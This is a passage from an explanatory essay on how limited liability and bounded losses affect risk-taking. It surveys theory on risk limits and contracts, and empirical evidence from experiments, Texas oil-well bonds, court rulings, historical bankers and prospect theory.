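- **The utility cost:** The disaster lowers expected utility by at most a × cD^η. Since D is of order 1/a, this cost is of order a^(1−η), which shrinks to zero as a does.
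- **The budget:** The trader is in effect selling protection against the disaster. The average payout, aD, hardly changes as a shrinks, but buyers pay that average multiplied by the state price, which grows without limit. The sale eventually raises enough to pay for any k.

Expected utility therefore approaches u(k), and k can be as large as the trader wants.

Suppose that protection against the worst fraction a of states costs √a per unit of cover, which is 0.1 for the worst 1%. A trader with no money wants to gain 1,000 in all other states. A loss of x lowers its utility by √x. The limit on expected shortfall at the 1% level is 100.

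| Probability of disaster | Permitted loss | Money raised | Fall in expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 109,000 | 1,090 | 0.033 |
| 1 in 1 million | 11 million | 11,000 | 0.0033 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.1 billion | 110,000 | 0.00033 |

The gain of 1,000 costs slightly less than 1,000 to buy, so even the amount raised in the first row is enough to buy it. Expected shortfall is exactly 100 in every row, and the disaster costs about 11 on average.

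A value-at-risk limit can increase the worst losses even of a trader with ordinary risk-averse preferences. Armstrong and Brigo cite a 2001 result by Basak and Shapiro, in which such a trader reduces some losses to meet the limit and pays for this by taking larger losses in the worst states.

### How realistic the assumptions are

Armstrong and Brigo acknowledge that real markets are not complete, and they expect the "infinitely bad" outcomes in their theorem to be only very bad in practice. *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (Armstrong and Brigo, 2020) examines which other markets have the same problem.

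In the example market, a trader could take a position that gains 1 with a probability of 99.99% and loses 99 otherwise. The position costs nothing, because selling the protection raises 0.99, which pays for the gain. Its expected shortfall at the 1% level is zero, because the gains in the worst 1% of cases exactly offset the loss. A position a million times larger would also cost nothing and have an expected shortfall of zero, so no limit on expected shortfall would restrict its size.

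Armstrong and Brigo call this kind of position a ρ-arbitrage, where ρ is the risk measure. It costs nothing or less, has a measured risk of zero or less, and has some chance of a gain. They study coherent risk measures, which satisfy a standard list of axioms. They prove that a limit based on a coherent measure fails to restrain a risk-neutral trader with limited liability exactly when the market contains a ρ-arbitrage. The proof assumes that the trader can buy any quantity without moving the price. They attribute the limit's failure to the axiom that doubling a position doubles its risk.

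In a complete market, a ρ-arbitrage for expected shortfall at level p exists exactly when some states have a state price, per unit of probability, of 1/p or more. At the 1% level, this means that some states must be priced at 100 times their probability or more. If all states are priced below that, an expected shortfall limit restrains the trader.

The Black–Scholes model, the standard model of option prices, always contains such states if the stock's average return differs from the safe rate, but they may be extremely unlikely. If the stock's Sharpe ratio (its average return above the safe rate divided by the standard deviation of its return) is 0.5 over the year, state prices reach 100 only when the return is about 9.5 standard deviations below average. The probability of this is roughly 1 in 10²¹, and no real market offers prices for such events. At a Sharpe ratio of 1, the probability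 is about 1 in 6 million.

A better test uses securities that people actually trade. Armstrong and Brigo examined options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and found that whether the problem appears depends heavily on the probability model. Under some plausible models with frequent extreme returns, expected-shortfall limits were ineffective even at very low levels of p. By contrast, for a trader who can hold only assets with normally distributed returns, a limit at the 1% level fails only if the best available Sharpe ratio is at least 2.665, which is unrealistic over a year or less.

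Buyers of protection also have to believe that somebody will pay them. A trader at a large bank can sell protection against a crash because the bank backs the promise, but a trader with only its own wealth would find few buyers for a promise to pay 1.1 billion.

### Limits based on a concave utility function

Armstrong and Brigo propose instead that the risk manager choose a concave utility function and require expected utility to stay above some minimum. For example, the manager could assign a utility of −x^γ to a loss of x, with γ above 1, and zero to any gain.

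In the example market, suppose that γ is 3 and the average cubed loss may not exceed 1 million. The trader may lose at most 10,000 in a disaster with a probability of 1 in a million, and selling protection against it raises only 10. If the probability is 1 in a trillion, the permitted loss rises to 1 million, but the sale raises only 1. Making the disaster rarer no longer helps the trader, because the permitted loss grows more slowly than the price of protection falls.

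A milder penalty, such as γ = 1.5, would not be enough in this market, because the permitted loss would grow faster than the price falls and the trader could again raise any amount. Armstrong and Brigo show that, for a trader who could not otherwise reach its maximum utility, the limit works if and only if the average of the state price raised to the power γ/(γ − 1) is finite. In the example, this requires γ to be above 2. In the Black–Scholes model, any γ above 1 is enough if the trader's utility has no upper bound.

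Their 2020 paper shows that any γ above 1 is also enough in a market with finitely many assets that anyone can buy or sell in any quantity at fixed prices. The only exception is a market with a true arbitrage, a free position that can gain but never lose. A limit that works in this sense stops the trader from reaching arbitrarily high expected utility, but the trader may still take more risk than the manager would like, so the manager also has to choose a suitable minimum.

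### Either the trader or the limit must respond to large losses

In *The Interplay between Utility and Risk in Portfolio Selection*, Baggiani, Herdegen and Khan (2025) study a trader who maximizes utility under a risk limit, in markets with finitely many assets, one trading period and no true arbitrage. They show that, under mild technical conditions, a best portfolio exists in every such market if and only if the trader's utility or the risk measure is sensitive to large losses. If a gamble with some chance of loss is scaled up enough, a trader with such a utility refuses it, and such a risk measure assigns it a positive risk.

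| Trader's utility | With no limit, a value-at-risk limit or an expected-shortfall limit | With a limit that is sensitive to large losses |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | Not in every market | Always |
| Square root with limited liability | Not in every market | Always |
| √x for gains, −x^0.8 for losses | Always | Always |
| 1 − e^(−x) | Always | Always |

"Not in every market" means that in at least one market, the trader can approach its highest possible utility by taking ever larger positions, all within the limit. A trader may still have a best portfolio in a particular market, but Baggiani and colleagues point out that regulators have to set limits without knowing the market in advance.

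Traders in the last two rows already fear large losses enough, so any limit works. For traders whose utility has a floor but no upper bound, the outcome depends entirely on which limit applies. Their results imply that an agent whose utility is bounded on both sides cannot get arbitrarily close to its highest utility in these markets, even without a limit. Every risky portfolio has some chance of a loss, and scaling it up does not make the loss less likely.

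Baggiani and colleagues describe a version of expected shortfall that passes their test. It limits the average loss at every level. For example, a bank might have to keep its average loss below 100 in the worst 1% of cases, below 300 in the worst 0.1%, and so on for ever smaller fractions. These limits may rise as steeply as the regulator likes, provided each is finite.

The average loss over all cases, with gains counted as zero, also passes. For the position that gains 1 or loses 99, it is 0.0099, and it grows in proportion to the position because gains cannot offset it. But a limit on the average loss fails in the complete market of the earlier example. If the limit is 10, a trader can raise 1,000 by selling protection that costs it 100,000 with a probability of 1 in 10,000. If the probability is 1 in a million, the trader can risk a loss of 10 million within the same limit and raise 10,000.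 With finitely many assets, a trader cannot keep making the loss rarer in this way, so whether the limit works depends on how finely traders can tailor their payoffs.

### Limits checked continuously

The limits in the theorem apply only to the final payoff, but banks usually check traders' positions at least once a day. *The Importance of Dynamic Risk Constraints for Limited Liability Operators* (Armstrong, Brigo and Tse, 2020) studies a limit that applies at every moment. A trader divides money between a safe asset and a stock that follows the Black–Scholes model. The risk manager estimates the possible loss over a short window, assuming the trader's holding stays the same, and requires the value at risk or expected shortfall of that loss to stay below the limit R.

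If interest is zero and the stock has average return μ and standard deviation σ, the expected shortfall at the 1% level for each dollar held over a window of Δ years is

2.665σ√Δ − μΔ

When this amount is positive, the limit caps the holding at R divided by it. When it is zero or negative, buying more stock never increases the measured risk, so the trader can hold as much as it likes. The limit therefore works if and only if the Sharpe ratio μ/σ is below 2.665/√Δ. For a stock whose average return is below the safe rate, the same condition applies to the ratio's absolute value. R sets the maximum holding when the limit works, but does not affect whether it works.

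In one numerical example, a stock has an average return of 15% and a standard deviation of 25%, and the window is 30 trading days. The Sharpe ratio is 0.6, below the threshold of about 7.7. If R equals the trader's initial capital, the trader can hold stock worth up to 4.7 times that capital. The window would have to be almost 20 years long for the limit to fail, so an ordinary stock will almost always meet the condition.

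The limit works because it stops the trader from constructing the disaster payoff. Without options, the trader would have to imitate that payoff by adjusting its holding as the stock price moves. If the price were close to the edge of the disaster region shortly before the final date, this would require an enormous holding, which the limit rules out. A simpler cap on the holding would have the same effect as the risk limit.

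The trader still gambles for resurrection, but the limit caps its stake. When the stock's average return equals the safe rate, the trader holds as much stock as the limit allows if its portfolio is below a threshold value, and none if it is above. Relaxing the limit allows larger bets and also raises the threshold, so the trader gambles at more portfolio values.

A limit can therefore work in the formal sense and still be too loose. Armstrong and colleagues calculate what the trading is worth to a risk-averse manager. With initial capital of 1, a small R makes the manager slightly better off because the trader takes a modest position in a stock that pays more than the safe rate. Once R exceeds about 1.3, the manager would rather have kept the original capital.

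Continuous checks stop working if the trader can buy and sell options freely, because the trader can then buy the disaster payoff directly, without ever holding much stock. If price changes push the position to its limit, the trader replaces it with a payoff whose disaster is rarer and larger. Armstrong and colleagues show that the trader can design this strategy so that it almost certainly needs only finitely many replacements. They suggest that limits based on a concave utility function, applied at every moment, would restrain such a trader. They also mention stress tests, which calculate the losses in specified scenarios.

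### Pay that removes the reason to gamble

An employer can also change the trader's incentives. *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2018) considers an employee whose effort affects output and whose pay cannot fall below some minimum. Before the final result, the employee learns how much they have produced so far and can gamble with it at no cost, as long as the gamble leaves average output unchanged.

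Suppose output can range from 0 to 100, and a risk-neutral employee gets a bonus of 20 for reaching 100 and nothing otherwise. An employee who has produced 60 will take a gamble with a 60% chance of 100 and a 40% chance of 0, because it raises expected pay from 0 to 12. If the employer instead paid a fifth of output, the employee would expect 12 with or without the gamble and would have no reason to take it.

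Barron and colleagues prove that whenever a contract makes the employee's utility convex over some range of output, the employee gambles across that range. They also prove that a contract that makes utility concave can induce the same effort without the gambling, and is at least as good for a risk-neutral or risk-averse employer.

If the employee is risk-neutral, the best such contract is linear. If the employee could not gamble, the employer would prefer to reserve pay for the highest outputs, because they are the best evidence of effort. That contract would be convex, and a linear one is as close to it as the employer can get without encouraging gambles. For a risk-averse employee, the best contract may make utility strictly concave over high outputs. When gambling is costly for the employee, the best contract can be slightly convex.

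Linear pay becomes expensive when the worst possible result is very bad. Suppose an employee is a trader who could lose as much as 900. Pay has to rise in a straight line from −900, or the trader could gain by risking a loss that large. If the trader gets nothing at −900 and a fifth of every unit above that, a result of 60 earns the trader 192, more than three times the result itself. The employer could offer a smaller share, but that would weaken the incentive to work. Barron and colleagues find that as the worst possible result gets worse, the level of effort that is best for the employer to induce approaches zero.

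The contract works because the trader's pay reaches its minimum only at the worst possible result, so no gamble can lead to a loss beyond that point. This would be impossible if losses had no limit, because pay with a minimum could be concave only if it were constant. An employer who wants to use linear pay therefore also needs a way to cap how much the trader can lose.

The employer may not want to prevent gambling. Shareholders who expect the government to rescue their bank also have limited losses, and may prefer risky trades. Barron and colleagues show that linear pay is still the best contract for such an employer when the employee is risk-neutral. It makes the employee indifferent between fair gambles, and therefore willing to take whichever ones the shareholders prefer. A law requiring linear pay would do little to protect the taxpayers who would pay for the rescue.

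## Do people and firms behave this way?

According to the models, people and firms take more risk and less care when someone else bears their worst losses. A good test of this needs a change in liability that leaves everything else the same, because companies with a lot to lose may differ from those with little in other ways, such as being more experienced or better run. Economists have created such changes in the laboratory and found others in insurance rules, a court ruling and marriage laws.

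### Investing a client's money

In *Heads We Both Win, Tails Only You Lose*, Ahrens and Bosch-Rosa (2019) had 130 people in a Berlin laboratory assess six unnamed German companies. For each company, participants saw eleven years of daily share prices, rescaled to end at €100. They estimated the chance that the price would be below €100 two years later, predicted the price, and decided how much of €10 to invest.

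In three of the six rounds, participants invested their own €10 and bore any loss. In the other three, half of them became bankers, who each invested a client's €10 while their own €10 stayed safe. The banker and the client split any gain equally, and the client bore any loss.

| Company | Median share invested, own money | Median share invested, client's money |
|---|---|---|
| BMW | 40–50% | 80% |
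| Daimler | 10–12.5% | 40% |
| Deutsche Telekom | 20–22.5% | 64.5% |
| Siemens | 16.5% | 50.5–90% |
| Infineon | 30% | 70–100% |
| Linde | 39.5% | 67.5–100% |

Ranges in the table show the different medians of two groups of sessions. After controlling for the company, the order of the rounds and the participants' personalities, Ahrens and Bosch-Rosa estimate that limited liability raised the share invested by 33 percentage points.

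They mainly wanted to know why the bankers invested more. Some economists think that people who profit from a risk persuade themselves that it is small, to avoid feeling uncomfortable about taking it. But the bankers' estimates of the probability of a loss were only 1.1 percentage points lower than those of people investing their own money, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants invested 0.64 percentage points less for each extra point of perceived risk, so this difference would explain less than 1 of the 33 extra points the bankers invested. Even a difference of 4.5 points, about the largest that fits the data, would explain only 3, so the bankers seem to have taken the extra risk knowingly. Beliefs might matter more in other settings. *Risk Taking Under Limited Liability and Moral Hazard* (Bosch-Rosa, Gietl and Heinemann, 2024) is a separate study of how large their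 role is.

The bankers also invested less than they could have. A banker who cared only about money would have invested the client's whole €10 in every company, since the banker could gain but never lose, but the median banker put only 40% of it into Daimler. The effect of the floor was large, but smaller than the models predict for a purely selfish agent.

When a participant became a banker, somebody else bore the losses and chose whether to take part. *Responsibility and Limited Liability in Decision Making for Others* (Füllbrunn and Luhan, 2019) separated the effect of limited liability from the effect of handling other people's money. Participants could invest up to €9 in a bet that lost the stake two-thirds of the time and otherwise returned it plus 2.5 times its amount. Each participant decided once for themselves and once as the manager of six clients.

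In one group of 140 people, managers had no stake in their clients' results and invested significantly less for clients than for themselves. They were also more cautious than usual when the same decision applied to their own €9. In another group of 105, managers received 5% of each client's gain and bore none of the losses. They invested significantly more for their clients than the first group did, and more than they invested for themselves. The fee was worth at most €2.25 on average, and to earn that much a manager had to risk €54 of clients' money.

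Earlier experiments on decisions for others had mixed results, so responsibility may not always make people careful. In this experiment it did, but a small one-sided bonus was enough to reverse the effect. Limited liability led the managers to expose clients to more risk than they accepted themselves, though the bet was still favourable after the fee, gaining clients about 12 cents on average for each euro invested.

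Nobody in these experiments could lose more than €10, and a manager who lost a client's money did not have to face the client or look for another job. Firms that can go bankrupt provide a test with much larger losses.

### Oil wells in Texas

When an oil or gas well stops producing, its owner should plug it with cement to keep it from polluting groundwater. If the owner goes bankrupt first, the state has to do the work. *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (Boomhower, 2015) describes how Texas tried to prevent this by requiring producers to hold surety bonds, under which an insurer promises to pay the state up to a fixed sum if the firm goes out of business and leaves environmental damage. The insurer typically charges 1–2.5% of that sum a year, but it may charge a firm with weak finances or a poor safety record more than 10–15%, or demand collateral.

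From 1991, a firm with a clean record could pay the state a $100 annual "Good Guy Fee" instead of posting a bond. Firms chose this option in 76% of licence renewals. A law passed in 2001 ended it. After that, a producer with five wells typically needed a $25,000 bond, which would cost $500 a year at a 2% premium and $3,750 at 15%.

Each firm had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, and its renewal month depended on when it had first applied for one. Firms therefore could not choose when the rule reached them, and those that renewed just before the deadline were much like those that renewed just after. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow”*, which accompanies a 2019 paper, gives the percentage of firms that left the industry each year, with years running from March to February:

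| Size of firm | 2001 | 2002 (rule takes effect) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5 | 28.3 | 8.4 |
| Second fifth | 9.9 | 22.1 | 6.6 |
| Middle fifth | 8.2 | 13.5 | 5.3 |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4 | 9.2 | 4.7 |
| Largest fifth | 7.0 | 7.1 | 4.3 |

Boomhower estimates that the rule raised the exit rate by 4.5 to 6.6 percentage points, depending on the method, from a base of about 10%. It may only have hastened some of these exits, since exit rates after 2002 were lower than before. Among the smallest 80% of firms, those that stayed cut their oil and gas output by almost 5% once they had a bond. Renewing a licence had no measurable effect on output in the three years before and after.

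Any new cost might have driven out small firms, most of which had annual revenues below $1 million. But the firms that left in 2002 were also unusually likely to be judgment-proof. Boomhower found that plugging all their wells would cost more than twice annual revenue for 22% of the firms that left, compared with 9.5% of those that stayed. The firms that left had also broken environmental rules 42% more often per well.

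The strongest sign that firms had been relying on bankruptcy is that they abandoned far fewer wells after the rule took effect. Before the rule, firms leaving the industry abandoned about 0.08 wells for each lease they operated (a lease is a parcel of land that may contain several wells). Afterwards they abandoned about 0.025, and the number of newly abandoned wells fell from about 16 a month to about 3. The bond gave departing firms a reason to plug their wells because the insurer could demand repayment from them, whereas a new cost alone would not have. The bond also removed many of the firms most likely to leave wells behind.

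Violations of water protection rules fell by about 23% after the law. A chart in the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) shows a clear fall among small drillers and no meaningful change among large ones. In Boomhower's 2015 version, blowouts (when drillers lose control of a well's pressure) fell by 44% per well being drilled, with no similar sudden fall in neighbouring Louisiana. These comparisons are less reliable than the one for exits because they cover several years before and after the law, and something else may have changed in that time.

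The Texas evidence bears more directly on how much care firms take than on whether they gamble. Plugging a well costs thousands of dollars, and the owner knows the bill is coming. A firm that leaves it unpaid is using the limit on its losses to avoid an expected cost, which doesn't require a taste for risk. Blowouts are rare disasters, so their decline fits the models of accidents better.

Boomhower (2019) reports in *Replication data for: Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* that most of the production small firms gave up moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped, but its costs to society may have exceeded its benefits.

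The bonds covered only part of the cost of plugging wells. A firm with 200 wells of average depth would have needed about $1.3 million to plug them at the state's estimate of $2 a foot, but its bond could be as low as $250,000. The Texas Tribune (2025) counted nearly 8,900 inactive wells in the state whose owners were bankrupt or no longer existed. At least eight had burst with brine since October 2024. Starting in September 2027, regulators must enforce new rules on plugging old wells.

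Owners can also sell a well before they have to pay to plug it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, tracked hundreds of thousands of well transfers across the United States from 1992 to 2023. Wells often changed hands as they aged and earned less, and the least valuable wells were especially likely to go to the least valuable firms. Transferred wells produced about as much as similar wells, but their owners were less likely to plug them. A buyer with few assets can outbid a richer one because it expects to pay less of the plugging cost, so liabilities can move from firms that would bear the full loss to firms whose losses are limited.

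### A court ruling and a marriage law

A large company can limit its losses by putting its dangerous activities into a subsidiary. If the subsidiary goes bankrupt, the parent usually loses only what it invested. American law makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. Cleaning up a site on the national priority list costs $43 million on average. Some federal courts used to make parents pay when an insolvent subsidiary could not, but in 1998 the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Bestfoods* limited this to parents that had operated the polluting plant themselves.

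The ruling changed the law in only some parts of the country, because courts elsewhere had already applied a narrow standard. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) uses this difference to study 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 subsidiary plants each. It compares plants in the two areas that had the same parent, and plants that used the same chemicals. In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection released 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground than the others.

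These plants did not produce more or employ more people. They made 15–17% fewer process changes aimed at reducing pollution, which suggests that the extra waste came from taking less care. The increase in waste occurred mainly in subsidiaries with weak finances. The judgment-proof model predicts this, because a parent's protection from liability matters only when the subsidiary cannot pay.

It was also concentrated in companies whose parents were close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities. Akey and Appel suggest that these companies may have cut spending on pollution control because they needed the cash for something more urgent. A shortage of cash cannot explain the whole difference, since companies in both areas could run short but only one group had gained protection. It may explain why weak companies took more advantage of the protection.

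Investors seem to have understood that the ruling was valuable to parent companies. Around the time of the oral arguments, shares in the parents with the most to gain rose by about 1% more than expected. The subsidiaries became more likely to have a high-risk credit score, but Akey and Appel found no statistically clear increase in the number that went out of business.

Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, studied bankers who were personally liable for some of their losses. In nineteenth-century New England, a husband's creditors could at first take much of the property his wife had brought into the marriage. New laws gave wives control of their own property, but only if they married after the laws passed. Two bankers in the same state could therefore stand to lose different amounts, depending on when they had married.

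Between 1867 and 1880, banks whose managers had married after such a law had more debt relative to their capital, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873–1878. Bankers who married after the law were probably younger, and younger people might take more risks anyway. But age would not easily explain why the effects were strongest among bankers whose liability had fallen the most.

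More risk-taking might still have been useful if it had funded good projects that cautious bankers turned down. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran examined whether about 1,000 manufacturers in the 1870 census used steam power, a new technology that required a large investment. Firms in counties with more bank capital were more likely to use it. It made no difference whether the bankers who controlled that capital had married before or after the law changed.

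### Distressed firms that became more cautious

In each of these studies, liability changed while the firm's finances initially stayed the same. Other studies examine firms whose finances get worse, bringing them closer to their floor. If such firms bet for resurrection, they should start to take more risk. The results conflict. Akey and Appel list three studies that support this prediction and three that do not.

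One of the studies against it, Erik Gilje's *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?* (2016), also concerns oil and gas. It compares how much producers spent on exploratory drilling, which often finds nothing, with how much they spent on drilling in fields already known to contain oil or gas. As producers came closer to distress, they spent a smaller share on exploration, even though a discovery might have rescued them.

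Todd Gormley and David Matsa, in *Growing Out of Trouble?* (2011), studied companies that learned they might face ruinous claims because their workers had been exposed to a chemical that scientists later identified as a cause of cancer. Companies with weak finances were especially likely to respond by buying large, unrelated businesses with steady income. These purchases made the whole company less likely to fail, even though it could have done nothing and relied on bankruptcy to limit its losses.

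Itzhak Ben-David, Ajay Palvia and René Stulz, in *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* (2019), found that distressed American banks slowed their lending, cut dividends and issued new shares in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014, two periods that each included a banking crisis. These banks also lowered the interest rates they paid on deposits, whereas a bank that wanted money for a last gamble would have raised them. Banks should be the clearest case of risk-seeking by firms that cannot cover their losses, because deposit insurance gives ordinary depositors little reason to worry about what a bank does with their money.

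Some banks may behave differently from the average, and a few that gamble heavily can cost a deposit insurer a great deal even if most distressed banks become careful. But these findings are hard to reconcile with a model in which every agent below a critical level of wealth takes the largest bet available.

### What might hold them back

Lenders may be one reason the firms in Gilje's study shifted away from risky drilling. A bank loan usually comes with conditions, and a borrower that breaks them or needs a new loan soon has to satisfy the lender. The shift was larger among firms with bank loans, debts due soon and strict loan conditions. This fits the model of short-term debt in which a firm stays cautious to get better terms from its next lender.

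Firms can also waste money to please lenders. *Drilling and Debt* (Gilje, Loutskina and Murphy, 2017) studied individual oil and gas projects and found that heavily indebted firms finished projects early, at the expense of long-run returns, particularly when they were about to renegotiate their debts. The evidence suggested that they did this to have more completed projects to offer as collateral, not to take a bigger gamble.

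Lenders' influence would also explain why the polluters and the distressed drillers behaved so differently. A lender can raise its interest rate, refuse a new loan or write conditions into the contract. People who live near a leaking well or a waste dump have no contract with the company and may not know about the danger for years. An agent near its floor could therefore be careful with its lenders' money while disregarding harm to strangers. The New England bankers fit this explanation less well, because their depositors had no federal insurance and could withdraw their money. Perhaps the depositors could not tell which loans were bad, especially when the bankers delayed admitting losses.

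Formal rules can hardly be the only reason the distressed American banks were careful. Banks reduced their debts by similar amounts in both periods that Ben-David and colleagues studied, although regulation was much stricter in the second, particularly on capital. The comparison doesn't show how banks would behave without any supervision, since supervisors were watching them in both periods.

The effect of future earnings is harder to test, because firms with good prospects differ from those without them in many other ways. The Texas evidence at least points in the expected direction. Firms abandoned wells when they were leaving the industry and had no future drilling profits to protect. Those that left when the bonds became compulsory also tended to have little revenue relative to their cleanup costs.

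The people who run a company may have more to lose than its shareholders. A shareholder with many investments can absorb the failure of one, but the managers of a failed company may lose their jobs, their reputations and much of their savings. Gormley and Matsa found that the companies buying unrelated businesses were often ones whose managers had a lot of their own money in the firm. Akey and Appel found the reverse pattern where pay rewarded risk. The increase in pollution came from companies whose executives earned more when the share price was volatile. A company's risk-taking therefore also depends on whether its managers share the protection that limited liability gives shareholders.

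### Do people's own ruinous losses stop counting?

All the floors discussed so far were external. Whether people also have an intrinsic bound depends on how they feel about losses they must bear themselves. The best-known evidence comes from experiments on prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979. They asked people to choose between losing 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of losing 4,000. Although the gamble loses 3,200 on average, 92% chose it. When the same amounts were gains, 80% chose the certain 3,000.

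Prospect theory explains these choices with a value curve that is concave for gains and convex for losses, and steeper for losses. Gains and losses are measured from a reference point, usually the person's present position. In *Optimal risk sharing, equilibria, and welfare with empirically realistic risk attitudes*, Lauzier, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe risk-seeking as the more common attitude to losses. Their evidence includes a review of 136 studies, a 2025 study of 109,658 people in China, and experiments with managers, professional investors and financial traders.

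A convex curve for losses need not level off. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated that the pain of a loss is proportional to its size raised to the power 0.88. On that curve, losing $10 million is about 7.6 times as bad as losing $1 million. For someone with a floor at a $1 million loss, the two would be equally bad. A gambler with their curve discounts very large losses enough for the seller in Hinnosaar's model to exploit, but still finds a larger loss worse than a smaller one.

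The probability of the loss also matters. The gamble above had an 80% chance of a loss, whereas ruinous losses are usually unlikely. Lauzier and colleagues report that people tend to avoid risk when they have a moderate or high chance of a gain and to seek it when the chance is small. The pattern reverses for losses, so people who would gamble to avoid a likely loss tend to be cautious about an unlikely one. This would explain why the same person may buy both lottery tickets and insurance. Caution about unlikely losses is close to the opposite of what we would expect from an agent with an intrinsic bound, which is most willing to accept a disaster when it is very unlikely.

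| | Likely loss | Unlikely loss |
|---|---|---|
| What experiments usually find | Risk-seeking | Risk-averse |
| Agent with an intrinsic bound, loss far beyond it | Depends on what it can win | Risk-seeking |

Most of these experiments used small or imaginary losses, and the curve may have a different shape when a loss would change somebody's life. Kahneman and Tversky thought in 1979 that the curve could be concave over some losses, because large losses often require people to change how they live. Their example was a person whose dislike of losses increases sharply near the amount that would force them to sell their house and move to a worse neighbourhood.

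In *Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns* (1980), Dan Laughhunn, John Payne and Roy Crum asked managers to choose between investments whose returns would all fall short of a target. Most managers preferred the riskier option when the possible losses were bearable, but many switched to the safer one when a loss could ruin the company. The choices were hypothetical and the losses were the company's, so the study does not directly measure how people value their own bankruptcy. But if ruinous losses had stopped mattering to these managers, they should have found the risky option more attractive.

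A person who follows prospect theory can still go bankrupt through a long series of smaller bets. Lauzier and colleagues cite a 2015 theoretical result by Ebert and Strack in which such a person, reconsidering at every step, keeps gambling until they are bankrupt. The gambler does not have to be indifferent to bankruptcy, because they never choose it in a single decision. However, it is controversial how to apply such theories to repeated choices, and the result depends on the gambler failing to commit to a stopping point.

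### People who cannot meet their needs

Poor people have reasons both to avoid risk and to take it. A loss could leave them without food or a home, but those who already lack these may feel they have little left to lose. Benoît de Courson and Daniel Nettle combined these ideas in the desperation-threshold model, which they developed in 2021 to explain why crime is common in deprived places. The model assumes that people try above all to keep enough resources to meet their basic needs.

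Suppose somebody needs $100 by the end of the week and can bet $50 on a fair coin flip. With $110, they should refuse, because losing would leave them $40 short. With $60, they are already short, and the bet gives them a 50% chance of having enough. With $500, they will have enough either way, so the bet matters much less. The model predicts that people become more cautious as they get poorer, until they fall below the threshold and start to take risks. This threshold resembles the critical wealth of a firm with limited liability, except that nobody else has to bear the person's losses.

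Setareh Radkani, Eleanor Holton and colleagues tested the model in *Desperation and inequality increase stealing* (2023), using an economic game with about 1,000 British and American adults. Players could work together, work alone or steal from each other, and paid a penalty if their resources were below a threshold. Players below the threshold stole more, even when stealing lost them money on average.

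The model also predicts that desperate people will ignore the severity of punishment, since they have so little to lose. But players below the threshold were still somewhat less likely to steal when the punishment was harsher. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing whether further losses stop mattering. The game created the threshold artificially, so it shows how people respond to a threshold once they have one, but doesn't show that real poverty works the same way.

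De Courson, Willem Frankenhuis and Nettle looked for the pattern outside the laboratory in *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking* (2025), using surveys of adults in Britain and France. They found support for both the risk avoidance and the risk taking that the model predicts. Surveys cannot rule out that taking risks made some people poor, and what people say about risk may differ from what they do.

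A threshold can also produce risk-seeking even if utility has no lower bound. In the example, the person with $60 would accept a coin flip for $50 even if every dollar below $100 mattered, as long as reaching $100 mattered much more. They might still refuse a bet that could leave them $1 million in debt. To tell a threshold from an intrinsic bound, an experimenter would have to make the possible loss much larger while keeping the prize and the odds the same, which would be unethical with real ruinous losses.

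## How do bounded and unbounded agents choose when the worst case is ruinous?

We can calculate how an intrinsic bound would change an agent's choices even where an experiment would be unethical. Suppose two agents bear all their own losses, and gaining x raises either agent's utility by 1 − e^(−x). The unbounded agent uses the same formula for losses, so losing L lowers its utility by e^L − 1, which grows without limit. Losing L lowers the bounded agent's utility by 2(1 − e^(−L)), which is always less than 2.

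The bounded agent minds a small loss of 0.1 almost twice as much as the unbounded agent does, and both mind a loss of about 0.69 equally. The table shows the largest loss each agent would risk for a chance to win 1.

| Chance of losing | Bounded agent | Unbounded agent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| 30% | 1.34 | 0.91 |
| 24% | Any loss | 1.10 |
| 10% | Any loss | 1.90 |
| 1% | Any loss | 4.15 |
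| 1 in a million | Any loss | 13.4 |

The bounded agent's 24% limit is g/(g + D), where g = 0.632 is the utility it gains by winning and D = 2 is the upper bound on the utility it can lose. The unbounded agent has a largest acceptable loss, however unlikely losing is. Making the loss ten times less likely raises that largest acceptable loss by only about 2.3, because each extra unit of loss multiplies the fall in utility by about 2.7.

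The agents also differ in how much they would pay to remove a risk. Suppose each faces a 0.1% chance of losing 10. The average loss is 0.01, which is the fair price of insurance. The bounded agent would pay about 0.001, and the unbounded agent would pay about 3.1. If the possible loss were 20, the bounded agent would still pay about 0.001, but the unbounded agent would pay 13.1. Neither agent looks sensible, because even with a possible loss of 10, the bounded agent refuses insurance at a fifth of the fair price and the unbounded agent would pay over 300 times the fair price.

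### How fast the tail thins

If an agent's utility is bounded, removing a disaster risk of probability p can raise its expected utility by at most p times the difference between its highest and lowest possible utility. This cap is the same however bad the disaster would be.

An unbounded agent has no such cap, and its concern about large losses depends on whether they become unlikely faster than they become painful. Suppose the probability of losing more than x is e^(−kx), so a lower k means a fatter tail. The table shows what each agent would pay to remove the whole risk.

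| k | Average loss | Bounded agent pays | Unbounded agent pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.69 | Any amount |

When k is 1, each extra unit of loss is about 2.7 times less likely and about 2.7 times worse. Each further unit of the tail therefore adds the same expected disutility, so the total is infinite. Lowering k from 1.1 to 1 barely affects the average loss or the bounded agent's payment, and an observer with limited data could hardly tell the two distributions apart.

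### The St Petersburg gamble in reverse

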